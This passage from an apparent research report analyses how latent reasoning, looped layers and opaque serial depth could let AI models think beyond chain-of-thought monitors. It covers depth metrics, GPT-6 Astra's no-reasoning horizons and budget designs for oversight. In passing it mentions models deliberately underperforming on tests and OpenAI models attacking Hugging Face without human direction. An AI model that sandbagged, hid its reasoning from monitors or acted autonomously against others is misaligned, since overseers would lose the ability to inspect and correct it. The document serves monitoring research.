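The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth of computation. The added depth comes mainly from its extra layers. Doubling the smallest model's context would add only 8 to its depth.

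Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates an upper bound on a network's circuit depth from its code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary models that use similar compute. However, the mixture-of-experts model they tested had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, so much of the gap comes from the difference in layer count.

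For other designs, they worked out how the depth grows. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the hidden state, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent steps. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
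| Latent chain of thought, if the vectors are unreadable | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps rewriting across tasks | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The recurrent network's formula has L + T because a hidden path can only go up through the layers or forward through the text. With latent chain of thought, the path can go through all L layers K times.

### Redwood Research's version

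Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user choose which points count as readable. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a point's contents, or looking at what training optimized that point to do. In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, turned the second idea into a fixed rule.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the latest version of this measure, which they call NLS depth. A path ends only at points that are "natural-language-rooted", which requires the following:

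- The model originally learned to produce the outputs at that point by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every possible output got its meaning from that training or is a marker with a known meaning, such as the end of a text.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat these outputs as another kind of data, such as a code for hidden states.
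- Training does not trace errors back through the outputs, as it does through hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this one.

Coconut's vectors fail this test because they are not tokens. The symbols in Abstract Chain-of-Thought are tokens, but they also fail because they had no meaning in the original training, so each one adds the depth of another forward pass. A full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text that passes the test, but the hidden state accompanying each token fails it, so the depth still grows with every token.

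A less obvious case is a model that translates its hidden state into English text after each step, then translates the text back into a vector before the next step. If training optimized the text for reconstructing the vector, it would count as unreadable, because it could be a code that only looks like prose.

Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes a model's NLS depth, even if it makes the written reasoning unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that a developer can calculate the depth from the architecture and the training plan before training.

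Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they allow up to 10²⁶ gates in a circuit. For Gemma 3 1B, they get a depth of 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. Rescaling steps account for 82 of the 169 operations in the original count for a short-window layer. Sheffield and colleagues run most of the rescaling in parallel with other operations, merge successive operations into one gate, and pack two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value. These changes reduce the layer's depth to 73.

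The two results describe the same model, so depths are comparable only if they were measured the same way. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

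L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state and S is the number of positions. The brackets mean rounding up. The term with d comes from the four large matrix multiplications in each layer, and the term with S comes from attention's sum over earlier positions. The 17 covers smaller operations, including the comparison of queries with keys. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, about 1% above the detailed count.

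Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 positions. The two logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer has a depth of

4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86

and the whole model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. The next table shows how this changes with loops or latent steps. It compares the results with 17,000, which according to Sheffield and colleagues no open model that reasons in text exceeds. They would be surprised if any closed model of this kind had more than twice that depth.

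| Design | NLS depth | Compared with 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once per token | 5,160 | 0.3 times |
| The same stack looped three times | 15,480 | 0.9 times |
| Looped four times | 20,640 | 1.2 times |
| Looped 32 times | 165,120 | 9.7 times |
| 1,000 latent steps, no loops | 5,160,000 | 304 times |

The first model stays at 5,160 whether it writes ten tokens of reasoning or 100,000. With latent steps, every additional step adds another 5,160.

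Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that if training computation keeps growing fivefold per year, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Running the whole stack of layers twice would double depth immediately.

Looping alone does not make a model unusually deep. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, argues that 32 layers looped twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and the formula gives both the same depth. For Huginn with 32 loops and a context of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives a depth of about 10,700, well below 17,000.

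That figure assumes that each loop has its own KV cache. Sheffield and colleagues point out that if all loops share one cache, the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Huginn's depth would then reach about 10 million over an answer of 1,000 tokens. Calculating the depth for a single token would leave out this growth.

### How much depends on the word "readable"

The choice of which points count as readable can change the result more than the rest of the calculation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several steps. The model passes vectors as well as the draft from one step to the next. Over 48 steps, the upper bound on depth is 608,016 if these vectors count as unreadable, but 23,571 if they count as readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary model. The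 figures come from the automatic calculator, so they are not comparable with Redwood's 17,000.

Soft Thinking uses mixtures of tokens as inputs, and the two groups disagree about whether these are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call them readable, because they are made of ordinary tokens and Soft Thinking doesn't change the model's training. Sheffield and colleagues call them unreadable, because a mixture of several words has no clear meaning in natural language. Under their rule, the depth grows with every step, although Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that most of the mixtures in QwQ-32B contained little besides one token.

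Readable points can also leave out the reasoning between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, but neither explains the change. A written chain of thought usually explains such changes better, because the model has learned to imitate human explanations, but both cases count the same under the measure.

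Sheffield and colleagues consider several stricter rules. One would count written reasoning as readable only if it looks like clear English, but then companies would have a reason to train it to look clear, which might make it a less accurate record. Another would require the model to perform equally well after someone rewords its reasoning. This would help expose hidden codes, but nobody could apply it before training. A simpler rule would accept any point that carries only a few bits. It requires much less judgment, but it would treat abstract symbols as no worse than words.

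### Parallel work and cheap steps

Depth is a poor measure of total computation. In the earlier example of a 40-layer model, adding 600 filler tokens to the prompt increased computation more than sixfold but increased depth, by Redwood's formula, only from 3,040 to 3,160.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly intended this. They chose circuit depth because it separates serial from parallel work, and the argument about working memory concerns serial work. But filler helps some models solve problems, so an overseer needs to look at more than depth to know how much a model can do without writing.

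Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the largest number of FLOPs that a system of one or more models can perform without readable text in between. A large group of models that exchange vectors would stand out by this measure, but a single latent-reasoning model would not, because even an ordinary forward pass over a long context takes a lot of computation. Depth can miss such a group because the models could communicate a great deal by sharing parts of their KV caches while barely increasing the depth.

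Depth can also be high for trivial reasons. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two procedures that repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers. Each procedure adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200, more than twice the depth of the whole 60-layer example. Yet with so few numbers and no learned weights, the procedures can't do any reasoning of their own. When Sheffield and colleagues leave them out, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

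They call this a flaw in their definition. They argue that a company in DeepSeek's position could explain it by disclosing only how many FLOPs and learned weights the long procedure uses. Gates that take 256-bit values could do the whole procedure in one step, but the definition would then need more changes to keep them from absorbing learned parts of the network. Another possible fix is to weight each path by the computation along it.

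Kimi-K3 is harder to judge. It uses a type of attention that updates a running summary of the text, which makes it deeper than a standard transformer of its size. This extra depth comes from a real part of the model's processing, and Sheffield and colleagues find it somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers. They expect such distortions to remain small compared with the depth that latent reasoning adds over a long answer.

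### What an architecture permits and what a model does

A model may not use the depth it has. Six latent steps raise Coconut's depth about sixfold, but GPT-2 trained with Coconut solved the ProsQA puzzles just as well without the latent steps. Going from four loops to eight nearly doubles Ouro's depth but lowers its MMLU score. A high depth therefore shows only that hidden reasoning could be long.

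Models can also get better at hidden reasoning without getting deeper. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought if their original training made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes help too. A developer can train a model to do in one forward pass several steps it used to write out, which leaves its NLS depth unchanged. OpenAI's statement that the depth of its Astra model is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is therefore weak evidence of how well Astra reasons without writing.

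Sheffield and colleagues agree that measuring depth can't replace direct tests of hidden reasoning, and they recommend using both. They add that direct tests have their own problems. A model may not use its full ability when told to answer immediately, or it may deliberately do badly. Training it on similar problems first can bring out abilities it already has, but can also teach it new ones. Direct tests also require a finished model, whereas a developer can calculate depth when deciding what to train.

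They also argue that depth matters even when a model doesn't use it. A model that could reason at length in its hidden states may write out all its reasoning for now, but further training could stop it from doing so without making it less capable. A shallow model would lose its ability to do long serial tasks if it stopped writing out its reasoning.

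## GPT-6 Astra and frontier models that answer without written reasoning

Outsiders can calculate an open model's depth from its code. For a closed model, they rely on the developer's disclosures and on tests of how much the model can do before it writes anything. Both kinds of evidence exist for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra's depth

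The Information published the first public account of the design, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, two days before the release. According to Hashim, the article cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* recounts that the article likened the technique to Huginn's and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning readable.

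A few hours later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied the looping. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to the post. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later, according to Kahn's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026). The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not the architecture.

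The public case for looping in Astra therefore rests on one anonymous source and a reply that did not contradict it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, considers looping highly likely, but adds that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

If the figure is right, 1,000 tokens from Astra involve no more serial steps than 2,000 tokens from GPT-4. The figure doesn't limit total computation, because a wider model does more arithmetic at the same depth. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so nobody outside the company can turn the ratio into an exact depth.

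*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. It assumes that a single pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4, but at least half as deep. If the total depth is limited to twice GPT-4's, a stack half as deep as GPT-4's could loop four times, and one two-thirds as deep could loop three times.

Greenblatt, who ran the filler tests described earlier, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had an adjustable loop count that OpenAI currently keeps low. Raising it would multiply the computation behind each token without changing any token count. In Huginn, Ouro and Parcae, extra loops stopped helping at around the number used in training, so the number of loops OpenAI trained Astra with matters as well as the number it runs today, but Pachocki's post included neither.

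### How far models get without writing

Depth limits what a model could do between tokens. To find out what models actually do, Ward and colleagues gave them tasks with no room for written reasoning in *Think Fast* (June 2026), their paper on no-reasoning time horizons. They compared each model's success rate with the time people need for the same tasks, which ranges from seconds to hours. They then fitted a curve that can be written as

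success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

where t is the time a person needs and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, after a correction for lucky guesses.

GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT time horizon of 3.0 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the team's earlier forecast, based on models released between 2019 and April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

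In that follow-up, the team ran Astra on 37 of its tests. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, so the tests contained too few tasks that were hard enough to show where its ability ends. The team therefore added hypothetical tests with tasks of two hours or more and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The result depends heavily on how many they added:

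| Hypothetical tests added | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 minutes to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 minutes to 37 minutes |

Leaving out the tests on which Astra's results barely varied gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this excludes Astra's best results. The team settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour and thinks 15 to 40 minutes is most likely.

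One reader objected that Astra might solve a good share of tasks that take people two to four hours, so the assumed failures would push the estimate down too far. The team replied that Astra does badly on several kinds of short puzzle, so it would surely fail some longer tests too. That makes a few failures plausible, but it doesn't justify assuming ten. The lower end of the range is more secure than the upper end, and even 8 minutes is above the team's forecast for 2028.

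The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made its own estimates using competition mathematics. In the system card, OpenAI reports them as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The institute warned that contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, may have inflated Astra's figure. It also had little time for testing.

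Competition problems circulate widely with their solutions, so contamination is a serious concern. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found large gains on many other kinds of task, which makes it less likely that leaked mathematics problems explain the whole jump. The next table shows some of the percentage scores without written reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
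| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a grid pattern) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic rules) | 3 | 15 |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. This doesn't prove that it can do ten steps in a row, because a model can combine lookups in parallel and cover all ten in about four rounds. Sudoku and KenKen puzzles often require a solver to try a number, follow the consequences and go back, and Astra still fails most of these puzzles when it can't write out its reasoning.

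A single horizon doesn't show this variation. On the tests that allowed a separate estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours. Astra can also succeed on tasks longer than its horizon. In the version with ten hypothetical tests, the fitted curve has h = 18.7 minutes and a = 0.55. By the formula, Astra would solve 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and about a quarter of those that take two hours.

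Also, the horizon measures how long people take, not how long or how deeply the model computes. A problem may take people half an hour because they write out calculations or try several methods, while a model may recognize a method from training and need only a few steps.

OpenAI says it does not currently plan to offer a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, but the team stopped Astra from reasoning in writing by using a system prompt and a low reasoning effort. In a related experiment with the same settings, Astra produced no hidden reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 answers, and adding filler raised its score on competition mathematics by up to 12 points.

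### Fewer tokens for better results

Astra also uses less text when it does reason in writing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. Astra used "substantially fewer output tokens", but the text of the announcement gives no counts.

OpenAI ran a similar test with flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, and Astra again used far fewer tokens. Memorized solutions are a less likely explanation for this result because the flaws became public after Astra's training data ended. Higgsfield AI, an OpenAI customer, reported that Astra used up to 20% fewer tokens than other models it had tested.

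According to Raschka's reading of OpenAI's charts, Astra writes less than Sol to reach the same accuracy, though it doesn't always write less when both run at the same range of effort settings. In the system card's monitoring tests, Astra's reasoning was also much shorter than Sol's when both ran at medium effort. The same effort setting can therefore produce different amounts of written reasoning in different models.

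An answer with fewer tokens can still take more computation. If each Astra token took twice as many FLOPs as a token from the model it replaced, an answer with 20% fewer tokens would take 60% more computation. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check this. Reusing layers saves only memory for weights, so any saving in computation has to come from a smaller model or shorter answers. Kahn, however, describes looping as a way to reduce the computing power each prompt needs.

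### More depth or better training

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers disagree about how much Astra's architecture contributed to this and to its greater ability to work without written reasoning.

In the post about GPT-4, Pachocki said that monitoring written reasoning was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. He gave some of those reasons in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), three days after Astra's release. One is that better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in writing.

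This explanation is plausible, and horizons had been growing for years before Astra, but looping may also have contributed. In the research described earlier, OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI confidently dismisses architecture only as the cause of a different change, Astra's greater ability to control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI found that this ability rose together with the ability to answer without written reasoning, but the correlation doesn't show what caused either.

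Raschka doubts that looping had much to do with Astra's success and gives more credit to better data and training methods. He argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, but adds computation before the next token, just as extra layers do. He accepts that a model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but the same happens when a developer makes an ordinary model larger. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar results, and Raschka has seen no strong concern that Sol is much harder to interpret because it uses fewer.

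Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence fits with greater depth being a significant factor. It adds that GPT-4 may be the wrong comparison, because OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as those models and still be consistent with Pachocki's statement.

By a rough calculation, such an increase would be large enough to matter. In the open models that Ward and colleagues studied, models with twice the horizon had only about 1.3 times as many layers. The institute's two figures, 3.6 and 30.9 minutes, differ by a factor of 8.6, or a little more than three doublings. At that rate, the difference corresponds to about 2.3 times as many layers, which is within Redwood's range.

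The calculation can't show that depth caused the jump. Deeper open models also tend to be larger and newer, which may explain their longer horizons, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* warns that the 1.3 figure is uncertain for such reasons. Repeated layers probably add less than new ones, as the scaling experiments with looped models found. Other things changed at the same time. According to Raschka, Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, and a training run of that size could bring large gains without looping.

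Raschka and Redwood can both be right. Raschka argues that loops work like extra layers, and Redwood is concerned that extra layers let a model do more without writing. If Astra uses loops, OpenAI, unlike outsiders, could measure their contribution by running the same weights with fewer loops and testing how much the horizon shrinks, although a model may also do worse simply because it wasn't trained with so few.

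### Whether other companies will go further

Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and adding more loops until nobody could follow the models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the choice "potentially reckless".

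Looping makes it easier to deepen a model further. To deepen an ordinary model, a developer has to train more layers, which makes the whole training run slower and more expensive, and the model's depth is fixed afterward. With a looped model, the developer can do most of the training with few loops and switch to more later, if the model has learned to use them.

Published models give some reason to doubt that companies will soon use hundreds of loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers found a third pass brought only small gains while making training slower and less stable. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from the same month, also uses two loops. Huginn's average of 32 loops is still the highest for a looped model of its size or larger, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*,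 which relies on an AI model's summary of the literature for this claim.

A few loops may help, however. Raschka describes *SMELT* (September 2026), which compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same computation per token, the same total parameters and the same cache. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made the hidden states narrower, then added experts to bring the parameter count back up. They estimate that this design reaches the same prediction error with 7 to 18% less training computation.

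Looped models performed worse than models with ordinary layers at equal computation in the experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues, but the looped models had fewer parameters. Adding experts makes up for that with little extra computation. The experiments went up to 54 billion parameters, so the advantage may not hold for the largest models. If it does, companies will have a commercial reason to use two loops, though not necessarily 20.

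### The same cap with a more capable model

Even when the computation per token is known, an output-token cap does not limit what a model achieves with that computation, because that depends on the weights. Training can therefore make a model more capable per token without changing its architecture, its depth or the cap.

When an output cap left room for only a number, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition mathematics problems and Astra solved 77%. A company that had judged GPT-5.5 too weak to worry about from its score could not have safely assumed the same of Astra. In Greenblatt's earlier test on what appears to be nearly the same set, GPT-4 solved 17%. By Pachocki's figure, Astra has at most twice GPT-4's depth, so it could do no more serial work in one token than GPT-4 could in two, yet it solved more than four times as many problems. The extra depth may explain some of the gain,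 and the two tests used different prompts, but better training probably accounts for much of it.

The same happens with longer caps. Suppose Luna needs 10,000 tokens for a task, 80% more than Sol. Sol then needs about 5,600 (10,000 divided by 1.8), so a 6,000-token cap would let Sol finish but not Luna. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for the same accuracy, so the cap would restrict it even less.

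A token cap chosen by testing one model is out of date when the next one arrives, even if both use the same number of FLOPs per token. Limits on FLOPs or serial depth still allow the same amount of computation when the model changes, but they have the same weakness because a better-trained model can do more with that computation.

There may be plenty of room for this to continue. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked specialists in circuit complexity how much a limit on depth rules out. He reports that they have so far agreed that the limit must be very low to rule out much. He thinks a limit in the hundreds, apparently counted in layers, is too high to give real assurance. Many ordinary transformers already have several dozen layers, and running the layers of a 60-layer model three or four times would bring its depth to 180 or 240.

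## Setting an inference budget when depth can vary

An inference budget limits how much a trained model may compute on a task. Some people set one to control costs, and others to limit how much a model can work out before it writes something they can read. An output-token cap serves both purposes for an ordinary transformer with a fixed prompt. When the number of loops or latent steps can vary, each purpose needs its own limit.

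### A token cap with a maximum loop count

Suppose a run processes at most T positions, counting every token of the prompt and the output as well as every latent step, and the model never loops more than R times at any position. The weights outside the loop take part once per position and those inside it at most R times, and each use of a weight costs 2 FLOPs. The total is therefore at most about

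2T × (N_fixed + R × N_core) FLOPs

plus attention's comparisons between positions. Those add at most about 2T²d × (L_fixed + R × L_core) FLOPs, where d is the width of the hidden state and the L terms are the numbers of layers outside and inside the loop.

A model like Huginn has 1.5 billion parameters inside the loop and 1.5 billion outside it. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, an output cap of 1,000 and a maximum of 32 loops, it performs at most 297 trillion FLOPs, plus about 13 trillion for attention. If the operator raises the maximum to 64 loops, the total excluding attention rises to at most 585 trillion, even though the token cap stays the same.

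A token cap still limits computation if R is fixed and the software enforces that value, but only someone who knows R can calculate the limit. The software also has to limit latent steps, because a cap on written tokens doesn't count them.

The bound holds even if a stopping rule picks the number of loops for each token, but actual compute can be well below it and vary by subject. Geiping and colleagues had Huginn stop looping once its predictions settled. It averaged 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. At 3 billion FLOPs per loop, that difference adds about 10 trillion FLOPs to a 1,000-token answer.

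T also has to include discarded draft tokens and any second pass over the prompt. If an agent delegates parts of a task to other copies of the model, T should include the positions those copies process.

Setting R near the number of loops used in training should cost little ability, because looped language models gain little from going beyond it.

### One computation, two token counts

The Huginn-like model uses 99 billion FLOPs per token with 32 loops (r = 32) and 15 billion with four (r = 4). Writing 1,000 tokens at r = 32 therefore takes as much computation as writing 6,600 tokens at r = 4. Both runs also make 132,000 layer passes, at 132 per token for r = 32 and 20 per token for r = 4.

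Attention adds 1.4 trillion FLOPs to the shorter run and 9.2 trillion to the longer one, because the longer run's later tokens attend to more preceding text. The longer run therefore takes about 8% more computation in total.

The next table adds a latent reasoner, the 10-billion-parameter model with 40 layers from earlier examples. It takes 500 latent steps and then writes 20 tokens. All figures exclude the prompt, and the FLOP counts also exclude attention.

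| | 1,000 tokens at r = 32 | 6,600 tokens at r = 4 | 500 latent steps, then 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 6,600 | 20 |
| Positions processed | 1,000 | 6,600 | 520 |
| Layer passes | 132,000 | 132,000 | 20,800 |
| FLOPs | 99 trillion | 99 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| Elapsed time | About 76 seconds | About 79 seconds | About as long as writing 520 tokens |
| Most layers in series without a readable token | 132 | 20 | About 20,000 |

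The times for the first two runs are based on the earlier measurements of Huginn on an H100 GPU. Those measurements stopped at 16 loops, so the time for 32 loops is a linear extrapolation.

An output-token cap of 2,000 would allow the first run and stop the second, although both use the same amount of computation. It would also allow the third, in which the model runs about 20,000 layers before it writes anything. If that model wrote 520 ordinary tokens instead, the first row of its column would change to 520 and the last to 40, and the other rows would stay the same.

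### Five units for a budget

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | What the meter must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Written reasoning, and filler that the model writes | Loops, latent steps and anything in the prompt | The number of tokens generated, including any that the customer can't see |
| All positions processed | Written reasoning, prompts, filler and latent steps | Loops and other repeated passes over the same positions | Every position the software ran, including vectors that never became text |
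| Layer passes | Everything that adds positions or loops | The size of each layer, and whether passes run in series or in parallel | The number of layers inside and outside the loop, and the loops run at each position |
| FLOPs | Everything that adds arithmetic, including larger layers and longer contexts | Serial depth, and whether people can read any of the steps | Active parameters inside and outside the loop, loop counts and context lengths |
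| Elapsed time | Steps that delay the answer | Work done in parallel, including overlapped loops | The hardware, the software and how many requests it handles at once |

Layer passes are a convenient unit for comparing runs of one model, but they work poorly for comparing different models. A pass through one layer takes 500 million FLOPs in the 10-billion-parameter model and 750 million in Huginn.

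Measuring FLOPs solves that problem, and a company can keep its token cap if it weights each token by the FLOPs used to produce it. If a token at r = 4 counts as one, a token at r = 32 from the Huginn-like model counts as 6.6, and a cap of 6,600 weighted tokens allows either of the first two runs.

Total FLOPs don't measure serial depth, however. Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model takes no latent steps but reads a 500-token prompt and writes 20 tokens. It processes 520 positions, makes 20,800 layer passes and performs 10.4 trillion FLOPs, as in the latent run. Four of the five units give the same result for both runs. But the model reads the prompt in parallel, so no more than 40 layers run in series before each token.

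Elapsed time would separate a run with many latent steps from one with few, because the steps have to run one after another. An outsider can also measure it without the company's help. But an answer may be slow because the server is busy or because the model generated reasoning tokens that the company hides, and a fast answer can involve a lot of computation if the model overlaps its loops.

### Limiting the total and the hidden depth

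A budget that serves both purposes needs one limit on total computation and another on how many layers can run in series between readable tokens. Suppose an operator allows 100 trillion FLOPs per task, not counting attention, and 150 layers in series between readable tokens. Both Huginn-like runs stay within these limits. The latent run uses about a tenth of the permitted computation, but its serial depth is more than 130 times the limit.

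The total limit covers cases that the depth limit misses. If someone adds 10,000 filler tokens to the prompt of the 10-billion-parameter model, the run takes more than 200 trillion FLOPs, but its depth stays at 40 layers. Tasks with long documents need a higher total limit, as they would with a cap on all tokens.

An operator who caps the number of positions, the loops at each position and the number of consecutive latent steps can calculate the maximums for both limits in advance, so neither limit requires measuring FLOPs while the model runs.

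The depth limit mainly helps people who want to know what a model was doing. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. If the models had planned the attack in latent steps, investigators could not have learned anything about the plan from a record of the models' total FLOPs.

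An operator also has to decide when the depth count restarts. If a model stores vectors at the end of one task and reads them during the next, hidden reasoning can continue across both, even if each task stays under the limit. Redwood Research's measure therefore uses the longest chain of such memories, and treats vectors sent between agents the same way. Redwood also considers a version that exempts very slow loops, such as one step per day or week, because fast reasoning loops are more worrying.

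Another rule that Redwood Research discusses would cap the FLOPs behind any single token at a fixed multiple of the average, excluding those used to read the prompt. Redwood suggested the cap because one possible definition of depth has a loophole that lets a model do nearly all its work in one pass and store the results for later tokens. Real-time control of robots might need an exemption, because its demands vary so much from moment to moment.

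This rule can't replace a depth limit, because it only compares each token's computation with the average. If a model ran 1,000 loops for every token, no token would exceed the average. In the latent run, the first token takes about 19 times the average computation, but the answer has only 20 tokens, so this ratio could never exceed 20, however many latent steps the model took.

Researchers have offered only rough figures for the depth limit itself. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post from September 2026, collects some of them, including two that are far apart. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but fears a gradual slide toward many loops. Another researcher, xuan, would be more alarmed if Astra did something like 100 forward passes' worth of computation before each token.

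### The case against limiting depth

A depth limit could rule out a cheaper way to get the same results. Hashim explains that looping is commercially valuable because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Geiping and colleagues add that a looped model does more arithmetic with each stored weight, so the processors that train it have to exchange less data. They also note that it needs less memory than a model that writes long chains of thought, because it can work with a shorter context.

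The memory saving depends on how the model stores its KV cache. If every loop has its own cache, the Huginn-like model stores keys and values for each layer pass and needs about 2.8 gigabytes for either 1,000 tokens at r = 32 or 6,600 tokens at r = 4. If all loops overwrite a single cache, the 1,000-token run needs about 0.17 gigabytes and the 6,600-token run needs about 1.1.

But a single cache also lets hidden results pass from one token to the next, so the longest hidden chain in the 1,000-token run could grow from 132 layers to more than 100,000. A strict depth limit would therefore rule out a single cache, along with its memory savings. Someone who only wants to control costs has no reason to set such a limit.

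Other people think a numerical limit is too permissive. According to Hashim, some think no company should risk weakening the monitoring of written reasoning to improve performance. A ban on loops would be simple and would give companies no number to raise later. However, it would forbid running 32 layers twice while allowing 64 layers run once, although both have the same depth. A depth limit is fairer to different designs, but it's harder to check and easier to relax.

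Another objection is that computation is a poor proxy for capability. The coding model that Yang and colleagues trained did much better with two loops than with one, rising from 14.0% to 31.0% on Multi-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks. The three-loop version used even more computation but did worse on average than the version without looping. Ranking these models by FLOPs per token would put the three-loop version first.

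Schwethelm and colleagues note that no scaling law yet compares looped and ordinary models with parameters, computation and memory all held equal. They also leave to future work a law that covers stopping gates and loop counts that vary during use. An operator can therefore calculate how much computation a budget allows, but has to test the model to see how well it performs within that budget.

Redwood Research suggests one such test for changes in architecture or training. A company would measure how much a change improves a model's scores without written reasoning, and compare that with the improvement in its overall scores. If the scores without written reasoning rose unusually fast by historical standards, the change would have made hidden reasoning disproportionately better. The test can detect improvements from training alone, which a depth limit would miss.

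### Who would disclose what

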